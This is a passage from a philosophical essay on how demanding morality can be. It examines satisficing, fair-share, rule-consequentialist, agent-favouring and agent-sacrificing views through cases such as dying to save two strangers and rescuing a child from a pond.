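A lower share, such as half, would let you live, but it would also let you leave a child to drown in a pond. As before, suppose that wading in costs you as much welfare as losing one day of life. The best total is then 80 units minus a day's welfare. If you let the child drown, you secure your own 40 units, which is slightly more than half of that total.

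| Share of the best total that you must secure | Fewest strangers you must die for | Must you save the child in the pond? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2 | Yes |
| Two thirds | 2 | Yes |
| Half | 3 | No |
| A quarter | 5 | No |

Any share low enough to let you refuse to die for two strangers also lets you walk past the child drowning in the pond. Some satisficers instead require a share of the largest improvement you could make. Doing nothing makes no improvement in either case, so you must both save the child and die for the strangers. Satisficing treats the two cases alike because it ignores how much you would sacrifice, and the demandingness objection is about that sacrifice.

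Satisficing consequentialism also permits pointless harm. Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of it in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* and argued that every one allows people to prevent a better outcome in order to bring about a worse one. Suppose a lifeboat is about to save five strangers. If two thirds of the best total is enough, you may tamper with the boat so that it saves only four, even if you gain nothing.

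Richard Yetter Chappell's *Satisficing by Effort* (2011) limits the effort required of you instead of the results. You must do as much good as you can without exceeding some maximum level of effort. Tampering with the lifeboat is then wrong, because leaving it alone is no harder. You must save the child, because that is easy, but you may refuse to die if dying would take more than the maximum effort. Chappell later measured the limit in willpower, which suits the rescue case better, since an act that kills you might take very little physical effort.

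Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, objects that any limit on required effort permits too much. A man in a rage might have to exceed that limit to stop himself from hitting someone, but hitting them would still be wrong. The sacrifices required also vary oddly with temperament. Someone unusually calm about death might have to die for the two strangers, while someone terrified of water might not have to save the child.

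A satisficer must also explain why the limit falls where it does. McElwee suggests asking when we would blame a typical person for doing too little. Someone moderately well off who gives away half their income clearly does enough, and someone who gives very little clearly doesn't. The line between them is blurred, but so is the line between bald and not bald. Most of us wouldn't blame a person for refusing to die for two strangers, so by this test refusing is permissible. This test is a reasonable way to locate the limit, but it relies on the same intuition Kagan wanted justified.

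### Doing your share

Liam Murphy proposed that morality requires no more of you than your share would be if everyone did theirs. Suppose that a thousand well-off people could end a famine by giving $500 each, and only ten of them give anything. On the impartial view, those ten must keep giving as long as each extra dollar does more good for the hungry than it would for them. On Murphy's view, each may stop at $500. He thinks it is unfair for your duty to grow because other people neglect theirs.

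This makes a large difference to charity but none to the rescue case. Nobody else can save the strangers, so nobody has failed to do their part, and you must still die to save two. Murphy can reply that his principle is meant to share a burden fairly, not to limit its size. Anyone who objects to the size of the burden will need another principle as well.

His view can also ask for too little. Suppose you and another person could save somebody's life by paying $10 each, but the other person refuses. On Murphy's view, you have no duty to pay the full $20. The appeal to fairness does not justify this, because the person who would die is not the one who refused to pay.

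### Rules that people could learn

Rule-consequentialists choose rules by how good their results would be, and then judge acts by those rules. In the version Hooker defends, an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would do the most good if the overwhelming majority of each new generation, about 90 per cent, internalised it. People who have internalised a code want to follow it and disapprove of those who break it. Hooker gives some priority to the worst off, but this doesn't affect the rescue case, where everyone has the same amount to lose.

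The burden of teaching a moral code counts against it. Ordinary people are attached to their own lives and to their families and friends, so Hooker says in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that there would be "enormous costs" in getting everyone to be as impartial as the maximising rule requires.

Suppose that in a population of a million, ten people in each generation have a chance to save two strangers by dying. If all ten do so, the net gain is 10 × 40, or 400 years of life. But nobody knows in advance who the ten will be, so everyone has to learn the rule. If the lessons, dread and guilt reduce each person's welfare by as much as losing a day of life, the total loss is about 2,740 years, and the rule does more harm than good. Teaching a rule that requires easy rescues would do much less harm, and the rule would apply more often. The best code would therefore require you to save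 the child but not to die for the two strangers, though it need not forbid that.

This is the kind of justification Kagan asked for, since it explains the permission to refuse by something other than intuition. In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Kagan had argued that act-utilitarianism is right about how demanding morality is. Hooker's 1991 article replied that rule-utilitarianism, the version in which the value is welfare, is considerably less demanding and more plausible. Hooker noted that Kagan and Brink both accepted testing moral theories against our considered judgements, so they could not dismiss rule-utilitarianism's better fit with those judgements as irrelevant. He added that the rules must be fairly general, because if they could be infinitely specific, the best code would give the same verdicts as act-utilitarianism.

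A moral code designed for a world where nearly everyone accepts it can have very bad results when they don't. Hooker imagines that ten people fall from a ship while you and nine others are on deck, each able to throw lifejackets. If everyone threw one, all ten would be safe, but nobody else does anything. If you followed a rule to throw one jacket each, nine people would drown. Hooker therefore includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, which means you must keep throwing.

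Without a limit, this rule might require you to die for the two strangers, whose deaths are surely a disaster. Hooker limits it by adding up everything that a person gives up over a lifetime. You must help people in great need even if the total cost to you is significant. But according to the review of *Ideal Code, Real World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he doesn't set the threshold so high that you would have to give up all other projects and close relationships, as you would by dying. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard, 2022) describes an exception he allows, in which you might have to sacrifice yourself if nothing else could save something like "a significant proportion of humanity".

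Robert Noggle illustrated an awkward result of the lifetime limit with the example of Alice, who has already given as much as she must when she comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond. Under Hooker's rule, she may walk on. Woollard would avoid this by separating emergencies from continuing needs such as poverty. On this view, you have to make substantial sacrifices in an emergency if you are personally involved, for instance because you are nearby and nobody else can help. Such emergencies are rare, so the duty won't take over your life.

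But in the rescue case you are personally involved, and Woollard thinks the sacrifice required of you can then be very large. In her view, a man about to retire must let a runaway trolley destroy the uninsured car that holds nearly all his savings if this would save a child. She could explain why he need not give up his life by appealing to her view that a person's body belongs to them and must remain mostly theirs to use. That limit is plausible, but it has little to do with how rarely emergencies happen.

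Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. In the rescue case, you know that living will leave the total 40 units lower, so it seems strange for someone who cares only about welfare to be reassured by what would happen if 90 per cent of people internalised a certain code. Hooker can answer that his theory doesn't rest on an overriding commitment to maximising welfare, since he supports it largely by how well it matches our moral convictions. That reply is fair, but it won't persuade someone who became a consequentialist because they wanted there to be as much welfare as possible.

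Demanding codes may also not be so hard to teach. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, observes that people have learned codes that go strongly against their own interests. Buddhist novices learn that there is no enduring self, and other people have learned to carry out suicide attacks. It is not clear that teaching them took much effort, apart from starting early. In the example above, if the rule took an hour from each person instead of a day, the total loss would be about 114 years, less than the 400 years gained, and the best code would require you to die.

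Sauchelli's deeper objection is that difficulty of teaching seems to be the wrong kind of reason for a permission. If you may spend 15 minutes counting blades of grass on your lawn instead of helping your community, it would be odd if the reason were that people find it hard to learn not to. Likewise, most people who think you may refuse to die for two strangers would say that this is because you would lose your life, not because of the difficulty of moral education.

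Sauchelli suggests a partial repair: count a difficulty when it comes from human nature, meaning traits that people typically have because of how our species evolved. The instinct for self-preservation would qualify, and counting blades of grass presumably would not. But he admits that some people are naturally violent, and we don't think a code should be more lenient about violence because they find it hard to change. Fear of death seems a better excuse than a violent temper even if both are equally hard to overcome, so something other than difficulty must explain the difference.

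## Views that let you put yourself first

A moral theory can let you refuse to die for two strangers simply because of what you would lose. It can do this by adding an agent-favouring permission to the duty to do as much good as possible. The permission lets you choose a smaller good for yourself over a larger good for others.

Only the person who would bear the loss has this permission. In the rescue case you may save yourself, but someone else who could save either you or the two strangers must save the strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the permission may cover people close to you, so you could save your own child rather than two strangers. Some would call saving your child a duty.

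The best-known version is the "agent-centred prerogative" that Scheffler (1994) defends in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, first published in 1982. Scheffler began with Bernard Williams's complaint that a utilitarian must be ready to drop the projects he has built his life around. But almost any moral theory will tell you to drop your projects if things get bad enough, so read this way, only an egoist could escape the complaint. Scheffler thought the real trouble was that utilitarians must attend to their own concerns in strict proportion to how much those concerns matter impartially, which is not how people care about their lives and friends. His prerogative lets people give their own concerns more weight than that.

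Consequentialists often say you should look after yourself because you will do more good that way. Scheffler's permission to put yourself first applies even when you will do less good. But he never forbids anyone to bring about the best outcome, so you may still die for the strangers.

### A multiplier

Kagan found Scheffler's formula for the prerogative garbled and restated it. In his version, you may multiply your own gains and losses by any number up to some maximum, M, when comparing them with other people's. This lets you decline to do the best act as long as the others would lose no more than M times what you would save.

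Suppose M is 10, so your 40 units count as up to 400. You may refuse to die for ten strangers, who stand to lose 400 between them, but you must die for eleven, who stand to lose 440. Since everyone in the rescue case has the same amount to lose, M is the largest number of strangers you may refuse to die for.

You don't have to use the multiplier, so you may also give your life to save two people. You must still save the child in the pond, since the day's welfare you would lose counts as ten days at most. The permission therefore passes the test that satisficing failed. If you are unwilling to die for three strangers but could safely save one of them with a rope, you must throw it, since that helps someone and you lose nothing.

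The multiplier also changes how much risk you must accept. With a multiplier of 10, you must attempt a rescue only if the number of people you can expect to save is more than ten times your chance of dying. The firefighter who can expect to save 0.6 lives at a 50 per cent risk of death may now stay outside. To save one stranger for certain, you must accept any risk below 10 per cent.

On this view, you must still donate a kidney, because the patient gains about 40 times as much as you can expect to lose. You could refuse only if M were above about 40.

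| Multiplier | Most strangers you may refuse to die for | Risk of death you must accept to save one stranger for certain | Must you donate a kidney? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the impartial view) | 1 | Anything short of certain death | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | Anything below 10 per cent | Yes |
| 30 | 30 | Anything below about 3.3 per cent | Yes |
| 240 | 240 | Anything below about 0.4 per cent | No |

The last row comes from an observation by Kagan. Most of us believe we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose that losing the money would reduce your welfare as much as losing two months of life. The stranger would lose 40 years, which is 240 times as long, so M must be at least 240. But then you may also let 240 people drown to save yourself, which some people would find acceptable and others shocking. The Encyclopedia reports the worry that any weight large enough to give plausible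 results in some cases will give implausible ones in others.

Frances Kamm and Theron Pummer, among others, suggest letting the multiplier grow with the size of the loss. You might be allowed to count your own headache five times as much as a stranger's, and the loss of your legs or your life twenty or thirty times as much. If your life counts thirty times, you must die for 31 strangers but not for 30, and you still can't use a large multiplier to avoid a headache. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* also replaces Scheffler's fixed multiplier. For some losses the multiplier might have no limit, so perhaps nobody ever has to accept being tortured to death, however many lives that would save.

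A growing multiplier fits the thought that death is a special kind of loss, but it doesn't solve the problem about the $10,000. If two months' welfare may count 240 times, a whole life must count at least 240 times too. A defender has to accept this or say that we should pay the $10,000. Fiona Woollard would presumably say we should pay when the stranger is dying in front of us, since she thinks a man must let a trolley destroy a car worth nearly all his savings to save a child.

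### Why your own good might count for more

Whichever of these numbers we choose, we still need a reason why you may multiply your own losses at all. Scheffler based the permission on a fact about human nature. We can rank outcomes impersonally, but each of us also has a personal point of view, from which our own projects matter more because they are ours. He called this the independence of the personal point of view, and thought a moral theory could reasonably take account of it by leaving people some freedom to depart from the impersonal ranking. He didn't claim that every adequate theory must do so.

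Scheffler acknowledged that a consequentialist can instead count how especially hard it is for people to abandon their projects when ranking outcomes. Kagan agreed that this was a rational response, but he could not see why permitting people to put themselves first was one too. Scheffler can't have meant that the permission is justified because people will favour themselves anyway, since that would justify every kind of selfishness. A limited permission doesn't match the personal point of view very well either, because many people care about their own lives far more than ten times as much as about a stranger's.

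Kagan suggested two ways to fill the gap, though he wasn't sure that either would work. Perhaps nothing can be a duty unless people are able to care enough to do it, and few could care enough about the general good to die for it. Or perhaps close relationships and commitments are so valuable that morality must leave room for them. Both ideas seem better suited to large sacrifices than to small ones. Lazar observes in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* that almost anyone could volunteer one evening a fortnight without losing their relationships or projects, but that many people still think volunteering is optional.

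Woollard starts instead from what it means for your body, time and possessions to belong to you. If you had to give them up whenever somebody else would benefit slightly more, they would be no more yours than anyone else's. Muñoz takes up a similar idea in *From Rights to Prerogatives*. You might refuse to give up your spare kidney because it is yours, and refuse to steal one from a healthy stranger because it is theirs. Neither reason implies that the kidney's owner matters more than the patient who needs it.

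"It's mine" is surprisingly hard to turn into an argument for keeping your kidney. If nobody else has a right to it, you wrong nobody by keeping it, but Muñoz points out that an act, such as dumping sludge on the moon, can be wrong without wronging anyone. Your right to decide without interference doesn't make the choice permissible either, because people have that right even when they vote for a terrible candidate. Muñoz concludes that the permission to refuse a sacrifice must come from rights you hold against yourself, which protect you from being harmed without your consent, even by you. If you decide to die for the strangers, you have consented, so your rights don't count against it. If you don't consent, your rights count against the sacrifice, much as a third person's would if you were thinking of sacrificing them.

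Some philosophers find the idea of a right against yourself paradoxical, because you could release yourself from the matching duty whenever you liked. Muñoz answers that people often release themselves from duties. For example, a student who has to sit an exam can get out of it by dropping the course.

Ownership could explain why so many people think donating a kidney is optional even though the donor stands to lose so little. It can't be the whole explanation of when you may refuse to help, since you also own your clothes, and you must still ruin them to save the child in the pond. Muñoz accepts that you would have to donate your kidney if it could save a thousand lives. So owning something gives you only a limited reason to keep it, and we still need to know how strong that reason is.

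Kamm thinks you may put yourself first because people are ends in themselves, and Lazar develops a similar thought. He says we are not "mere sites for the realisation of value", like cells in a spreadsheet that matter only for what they add to the total. If you had to accept a loss of X whenever somebody else would gain X + 1, you would matter only in that way. Lazar believes each of us matters unconditionally, so you may refuse such a trade.

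Portmore imagines a world where everybody is already happy and scientists could use all your blood to make a drug that would give eight billion and one people one extra unit of welfare each. A unit is the mildest pleasure for the briefest moment. You would die and lose eight billion units, so the total would rise by one. It is very hard to believe that you would be morally required to agree.

But Lazar's argument works best against trades like this, where the net gain is tiny compared with the loss. In the rescue case, two strangers would together gain twice what you would lose. Someone could agree that you matter unconditionally and still set the multiplier at 1.1, which would require you to die for two. Lazar admits that his argument shows only that we have some permissions, not what their limits are.

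He thinks there are limits to putting yourself first. Other people matter too, so you must make reasonable sacrifices for them. He argues that if you could permissibly kill one person to save some number of others, there must also be some number for whom you would have to give your own life.

Kagan objected to Kamm that you also have a special status if other people must make sacrifices for you. From the strangers' side this is a fair point, since being an end in yourself does you little good if everyone may let you drown. Lazar replies that people can have both kinds of status, because others must make reasonable sacrifices for you, though not every sacrifice that would benefit you slightly more than it burdens them. But the dispute between Kagan and his opponents is about which sacrifices are reasonable.

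Garrett Cullity argued that a view without such permissions contradicts itself. If it is wrong to spend $1,000 on your own pleasures, it must also be wrong for the people you help to spend the money on theirs, and you surely can't have a duty to help them do wrong. Richard Arneson answered that their pleasure would be good for them even if they were wrong to pursue it. Since they are worse off, they would also gain more from the money than you would. Arneson's reply seems right, so a consequentialist can consistently reject them.

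### A reason to save yourself, or only a permission

Suppose your reason to save yourself is ten times as strong as your reason to save a stranger, and you must always act on the stronger reason. Then you must die to save eleven strangers. If there are only nine, you must save yourself, and dying for them would be wrong. You have a choice only when there are exactly ten. This example illustrates the problem Kagan raised for Thomas Nagel.

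Derek Parfit answered that we can't compare such reasons precisely. On his view, over some range, perhaps from two strangers to several hundred, neither reason is stronger and you may act on either. The comparison is plausibly rough. But the Encyclopedia, following Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert, questions whether you would lose your freedom to choose if the reasons turned out to have exact strengths. It seems odd that a heroic death should be permissible only because the comparison is vague.

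Portmore avoids the problem by ranking acts twice, once by moral reasons alone and once by all your reasons, including self-interested ones. He thinks your own welfare gives you a reason to act, but not a moral one. According to *Accommodating Options*, also by Lazar, Portmore counts an act as morally permissible unless some alternative is both morally better and better all things considered. If you could die to save two strangers, dying is morally better and living is better all things considered. Neither is better in both ways, so both are morally permissible.

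You then have less reason to die for two strangers than to live, so dying for them is irrational. With enough strangers, dying would be better in both ways, and refusing would be wrong. So unless your reasons tie or can't be compared, no number of strangers would make dying for them both optional and rational.

Portmore tried to remove this result by judging whole courses of action rather than single acts. You can volunteer at the food bank today and relax tomorrow, or relax today and volunteer tomorrow. Both plans reasonably balance helping others with helping yourself, so either choice today is rational. But if you die for two strangers, you can't balance that sacrifice by doing something for yourself later. Portmore accepts that the sacrifice is morally allowed but irrational, and says he only needed to show that most acts beyond duty are rational.

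When a lifeboat volunteer drowns saving two people, few of us think she made a mistake of any kind, and many would hope to act as she did. This counts against Portmore's view that her sacrifice is irrational, even if "irrational" means only that she gave up more than she had most reason to. The Encyclopedia points out another oddity in his view: a life spent giving almost everything to famine relief is irrational, yet nearly every gift in it is rational, because until late in life you could still restore the balance by doing more for yourself.

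Elizabeth Harman and Brian McElwee instead think that you have most reason to help others. Because helping would require a sacrifice, they think refusing can be a mistake without being morally wrong. On this view the hero is not irrational, but the person who stays on the bank makes a mistake. Most defenders of ordinary morality think that neither person makes a mistake.

Lazar objects to Portmore's claim that your own welfare is not a moral reason for you to act. Suppose you find some food that belongs to nobody, and it would bring you 100 units of happiness but somebody else only 10. If your own welfare doesn't count morally, leaving the food is morally better, and you may take it only because you are allowed to be selfish. That seems an unfair description of taking the food when you are the person who would benefit most. If your welfare does count, taking the food is better both morally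 and for you, and it would be wrong to leave it as a kindness, but most people think you may do either.

Scheffler's multiplier avoids these difficulties because it permits you to favour yourself but never requires it. If your permission to save yourself is strong enough to override a duty to save ten people, it also overrides a duty to save nine or two. Since it never makes dying for them wrong or irrational, you may choose either option across a range of numbers, even if all the strengths are exact.

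The drawback is that a permission alone gives you no reason to look after yourself. If your only reason to do so comes from the impartial duty to promote welfare, it is a moral reason, and neglecting yourself is morally wrong. Portmore's example is Abe, alone on a desert island, who sits by an ant hill and lets the ants bite him. Abe is foolish, but it is strange to call him immoral. One could add a personal reason for him to get up, but then one would have to explain why the same reason doesn't count against dying for two strangers. This problem is worse for permissions to give up more than others gain.

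Some grounds for the permission fit this structure better than others. If your body belongs to you, you may keep it or give it away, and neither is unreasonable. The personal point of view fits less well, because caring more about your own life seems to be a reason to save it.

### Killing to save yourself

Kagan's most damaging objection is that Scheffler's multiplier permits too much. The multiplier compares how much each side loses but takes no account of who causes the loss. If you may let ten strangers die to save yourself, you may apparently also kill ten strangers to save yourself, which even the impartial view forbids.

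Kagan's example is a rich uncle who would leave you $10,000. If the multiplier is large enough to let you keep $10,000 instead of saving a stranger's life, it is also large enough to let you kill your uncle for the same sum. A multiplier low enough to make the murder wrong would also require you to pay $10,000 to save the stranger.

The obvious reply is to add a constraint on killing, a ban that holds even when killing would have the best outcome. Scheffler didn't accept constraints, because he found it surprisingly hard to see what principle could underlie them. The Encyclopedia concludes that anyone who wants the permission to put themselves first must also accept the constraint.

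Kagan then asks why your own interests should weigh against the duty to rescue but not against the ban on killing. One answer is that they weigh against both, but the ban is much stronger. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only to save at least a hundred others, and your permission to save your own life is as strong as a duty to save ten. The permission alone could never justify the killing, but it might be enough when added to the reasons for saving the others, if you were one of ninety people the killing would save.

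Others say that your own stake never counts in favour of killing. Still others think it sometimes does, for instance when an innocent man falling from a cliff will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. But they would not let you throw a bystander into the path of a runaway trolley to save yourself, and it is hard to explain why your interests count in one case and not the other.

A better answer is that the permission and the constraint come from the same source. In Muñoz's view, you needn't give up your body because it is yours, and you may not destroy your uncle's body because it is his. Lazar says that killing someone for a slightly larger benefit to yourself would treat them as a mere site for value. Scheffler can't explain the constraint by appealing to the personal point of view, because you care especially about your own life whether you would save it by staying on the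 bank or by killing someone.

### Small sacrifices that add up

If you came across another child drowning in a pond every day, a multiplier of 10 on your own interests would still require you to save each one. After 40 years you would have saved about 14,600 children and given up everything. Applying the multiplier to the whole series doesn't change this, because the ratio of benefit to loss is the same for the series as for each rescue.

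Defenders can accept that you must give up your life one day at a time to save strangers. With a multiplier of 10, you would also have to die at once to save 14,600 strangers, so it isn't absurd to require the same sacrifice spread over many days. Their view also requires less than the impartial view, since it doesn't require small sacrifices that bring only slightly larger benefits. But many people think you could stop after a few hundred pond rescues.

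Like Hooker's view, a fixed limit on a person's total sacrifice would let someone who had reached it leave the next child to drown. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer suggests that the permission should instead grow stronger as your sacrifices add up. Suppose the multiplier starts at 10 and doubles with each year of welfare you have given up. It reaches 14,600 after about ten and a half years, and from then on you may stop. By that point you would have saved more than 3,800 children.

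The Encyclopedia also holds that you must always save a life when you have almost nothing to lose, such as clean clothes, however much you have already done. This is hard to reconcile with being allowed to walk past the next pond, since you would lose as little in that rescue as in the first. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Pummer also counts the sacrifices you will make in the future, which may help. Someone with hundreds of ponds still ahead stands to lose more than clean clothes, but someone at the last pond does not and could still have a duty to wade in.

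Your permission to put yourself first might also weaken if you have done less than you should. Perhaps somebody who has spent a lifetime refusing to help must now make a sacrifice that another person could decline. People who take up charity work when they retire, to give something back, may feel this way. The Encyclopedia adds that even the most selfish person should never have to die for two strangers, so the permission can weaken only so far.

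### Saving one when you could save both

In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton found a puzzle for views that let you put yourself first. Two children are in danger. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice your arms and save either one child or both. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is a great sacrifice. But it would be wrong to save only one, because you could have saved the other without losing anything more. It seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

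That is hard to accept. If you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other, a good moral theory would hardly imply that you should stay at home. Scheffler's multiplier leads to the same puzzle in the rescue case. With a multiplier of 10, you may refuse to die for two strangers, but if you are dying anyway, the loss of your life doesn't justify saving only one of them.

Horton argues that your duty depends on whether you are willing to make the sacrifice. If you aren't willing to lose your arms, you may do nothing. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, you must save both. In that case, if you won't save both, you should at least save one.

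Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two difficulties for Horton's view. Anyone who makes a sacrifice must have been willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who makes one has ever gone beyond their duty. Horton's solution also seems to favour mean people. If you are willing to give up your arms but in the end can't bring yourself to do it, you have acted wrongly, while somebody who was never willing has not, although you both did the same thing.

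Pummer prefers to reject the step from "doing nothing is permissible and saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, do nothing". Suppose you can save a hundred children by pressing a button that will also drop you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button would do the same and also save another child's foot. It is permissible to press neither, and it would be wrong to press the first when you could press the second. But it would be absurd to conclude that if you won't press the second button, you should let the hundred children die. The step often looks sound in other cases. For example, if you can say something nice, something nasty or nothing, and you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing.

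Pummer says instead that you have a conditional permission. If you aren't going to save both children, you may save one or do nothing. Saving only one is still wrong, because you could have saved the other without sacrificing anything more. Gordon-Solmon (2020) gives a similar explanation of why this is wrong. Your permission exists to protect your arms, so it no longer applies once you have given them up.

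Lazar mentions that we could avoid the puzzle by comparing each rescue only with doing nothing. Saving one child and losing your arms would then be optional, whatever else you could have done. He suspects this is the conventional view, though he doesn't say it is correct. It would also let you leave the second child to die for no reason, which is much harder to accept than Pummer's conclusion.

The puzzle arises in charitable giving as well as in dramatic rescues. Even if you are permitted to keep $5,000 that could save two lives, it may be wrong to give it to a charity that would save only one, when giving it to a charity that would save two would cost you no more. On Pummer's view, the wrongness of giving to the less effective charity is no reason to keep the money.

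## Views that let you put yourself last

Suppose the rescue case involves only one stranger, and she has 20 years ahead of her instead of 40. If you die for her, the total is 20 units, and if you refuse, it is 40, so on the impartial view dying for her would be wrong. Most people would call it generous, or perhaps foolish, but not immoral. A permission to give your own good extra weight doesn't justify the sacrifice, because it only gives you more reason to live. Common sense seems to include an agent-sacrificing permission, which lets you choose a smaller good for others over a larger good for yourself.

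Benjamin Lange, in *Other-Sacrificing Options*, credits Michael Stocker with first noticing the permission to put yourself last, in 1976. Lange illustrates it with two choices. If you can give one unit of benefit to a close friend or five to yourself, you may give the one unit to your friend. But if you can give one unit to one friend or five to another, equally close friend, many people think you must give the five. Philosophers call this difference the self-other asymmetry. Michael Slote, who explored it in the 1980s, pointed out that it also appears when nobody else is involved. That is why it seems strange to call Abe, the castaway who lets the ants bite him, immoral.

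People put themselves last in everyday life more often than in rescues. Portmore gives the example of handing your last two aspirins to someone whose headache is slightly milder than yours. If you would have benefited more from the aspirins, a utilitarian has to say the gift was wrong.

### A skipped film and a torn ticket

In *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice* (1993), Theodore Sider wanted to show that the asymmetry is real and then to fit it into utilitarianism. He looked for pairs of cases in which the options match one for one in value but the matching acts differ morally. A theory that judges acts by those values alone must give the same verdict in both cases, so one such pair would show that the theory is wrong.

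His pair of cases features Gallant and Goofus, the polite boy and the rude boy of an American children's comic strip. In one case, Gallant can go to a film and get five units of pleasure, or stay at home and get none. He doesn't feel like going, so he stays at home. In the other case, Gallant would love to go but has no ticket. Goofus has one that only Gallant can use, and it makes no difference to Goofus whether Gallant goes, but he tears it up out of spite. In both cases Gallant gets no pleasure when he could have had five units, but only Goofus acts wrongly.

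Gallant wants to see the film in only one of the cases, so a utilitarian could reply that the values were wrong. If what counts is getting what you want, Gallant does best by staying at home when he doesn't want to go, and we might even doubt that he has sacrificed anything. But Goofus frustrates a desire, so the difference between them would have nothing to do with whether the person affected is oneself or someone else.

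Sider answered by changing the first case so that Gallant really wants to see the film but stays at home anyway. This is odd, and perhaps irrational, but not immoral. It would be wrong for Goofus to keep him at home, although this would frustrate Gallant's desires just as much. Sider also noticed that, in the original case, counting desires has the absurd result that Gallant acts wrongly if he goes to the film without wanting to, because he gets less of what he wants.

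He conjectured that the asymmetry would reappear on any plausible account of what is good for people. His evidence, which he called "meager", was that the asymmetry had survived one change in the account of value and that the general pattern seems intuitive whatever the good is. That is fair, but the pattern is strong. However we measure Gallant's good, we can imagine him passing it up, and it is hard to see that as a moral failing.

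### From ignoring yourself to being free to

The simplest repair is to leave the agent out of the calculation, so that you must do whatever is best for everyone else. Gallant may then stay at home, since nobody else is affected, and Goofus must hand over the ticket. But Sider rejected this rule because it demands far too much. You would have to undergo extreme pain if that were the only way to spare somebody a minor inconvenience, and in the rescue case you would have to die to give a stranger one more day.

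Sider thought you may ignore your own welfare but don't have to, and that the mistake was to turn this permission into a requirement. His rule, self/other utilitarianism, therefore compares outcomes twice, once counting everybody and once counting everybody except you. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better in both comparisons.

Letting two strangers die is wrong, because sacrificing yourself to save them is better in total (80 units against 40) and better for everyone but you (80 against none). In the case of the stranger who has 20 years left, sacrificing yourself is better for others, but living is better in total. Neither option is better on both counts, so you may do either.

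| If you die, you save | Total if you die / live | Others' total if you die / live | On the impartial view | On Sider's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers with 40 years each | 80 / 40 | 80 / 0 | You must die | You must die |
| One stranger with 20 years | 20 / 40 | 20 / 0 | Dying is wrong | You may do either |
| Nobody | 0 / 40 | 0 / 0 | Dying is wrong | You may do either |
| Two strangers, but if you live you will save three others later | 80 / 160 | 80 / 120 | Dying is wrong | Dying is wrong |

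As the last row shows, the rule doesn't permit every heroic death, because you may disregard your own loss but not the losses of the people you would have saved later.

The rule also never excuses you from a sacrifice that the impartial view demands. If an act leaves you worse off but still raises the total, other people must gain more than you lose. The act is then better both for them and in total, so refusing is wrong. The rule still requires you to die for two strangers and to donate a kidney. Portmore complains that it also still requires you to give up all your blood for the drug that makes everyone else slightly happier.

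The rule does permit some sacrifices that the impartial view forbids. Suppose a firefighter's chance of saving anyone is so low that the impartial view requires him to stay outside. If we apply the rule to expected welfare, he may go in, because that is better for the people in the building.

Sider thought his view still counted as utilitarian, because the right act is the one that ranks highest on a suitable scale. He granted that the scale differs from person to person, and it doesn't measure how good outcomes are. He agreed that dying for the old stranger makes the world worse, and claimed only that you may do it.

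Michael Cholbi (2020), in *Must I Benefit Myself?*, argues that this rule is ad hoc, because although it gives better verdicts, nothing in consequentialism explains why your own welfare should be the one thing you may leave out. His central example is Igor, a frail and isolated old man who enjoys his life but stays in his flat during a fire, knowing he could well die. Nobody else is affected, and Cholbi thinks Igor does nothing wrong. He thinks Sider's rule condemns Igor, but this seems to be a mistake. Staying is no worse for other people than leaving, so leaving isn't better on both counts, and Igor may stay for the same reason Gallant may skip the film.

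The complaint that the rule lacks a rationale is harder to answer. Cholbi's own explanation is that people have authority over their own good. A soldier who gets an order stops weighing certain reasons because the order excludes them. Cholbi suggests that you may similarly exclude your own welfare from a moral decision, without needing a good enough reason to do so. This would explain why we don't ask whether Gallant had a good reason to stay at home before deciding that he did nothing wrong. But as Cholbi says, the idea is hard to reconcile with consequentialism, on which a loss of welfare counts no matter whose it is.

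### Small sacrifices and large ones

Clay Splawn (2001), in *The Self-other Asymmetry and Act-utilitarianism*, called Sider's theory the best attempt so far to combine the asymmetry with utilitarianism, but argued that it fails and that any theory that succeeded would no longer be recognisably act-utilitarian. Elizabeth Ashford (2001), in *A Response to Splawn*, defended Sider in part, arguing that he does achieve the kind of maximising he wanted, which requires you to maximise everyone's welfare except your own. But she agreed that Splawn had identified important ways in which the theory fails to match common sense, and explained them differently.

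Christopher Meacham's *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent* (2022) shows the difficulty with an example inspired by Splawn's objection. A parent can work no overtime, one week or two weeks to buy a child a birthday present. With either amount of overtime, the parent loses more than the child gains.

| Option | Parent | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overtime | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One week | 8 | 11 | 19 |
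| Two weeks | 7 | 12 | 19 |

Meacham takes Sider's rule to permit an act only if it is the best in total or the best for others. One week of overtime is neither, so it would be wrong, while doing nothing and working two weeks would both be permissible. As Sider stated the rule, one week is permissible, because two weeks is better for the child but only equal in total. But the problem returns if the numbers change slightly. If two weeks would leave the parent with 7.9 and the child with 11.9, the total is 19.8, and two weeks is better than one both in total and for the child. The parent may then do nothing, or work two weeks to give a lavish present, but may not work one week to give a modest one.

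Portmore's *Dual Ranking Act Consequentialism* (2008) defends a similar theory against this objection. According to Meacham, Portmore replies that the parent who stops at one week is unreasonably selfish, because the sacrifice is inefficient. In the table, the child gets half of what the parent gives up in one week and two thirds of what the parent gives up in two. Meacham answers that sacrifices don't have to be efficient. If they did, and selling your leg to pay for your child's education were more efficient than working overtime for a present, you could not permissibly buy the present unless you sold the leg.

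Meacham is right about the leg, but the parent in the altered example is a harder case. After giving up two units, the parent could give the child another 0.9 by giving up a further 0.1. Sider's rule requires this because the child would gain more than the parent would lose, and it requires you to die for two strangers for the same reason. So the example partly repeats the demandingness objection. Someone who thinks that parents may keep the 0.1 wants them to be free to favour themselves a little as well as to sacrifice themselves, and Sider never tried to permit favouring yourself.

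### Consent instead of the self

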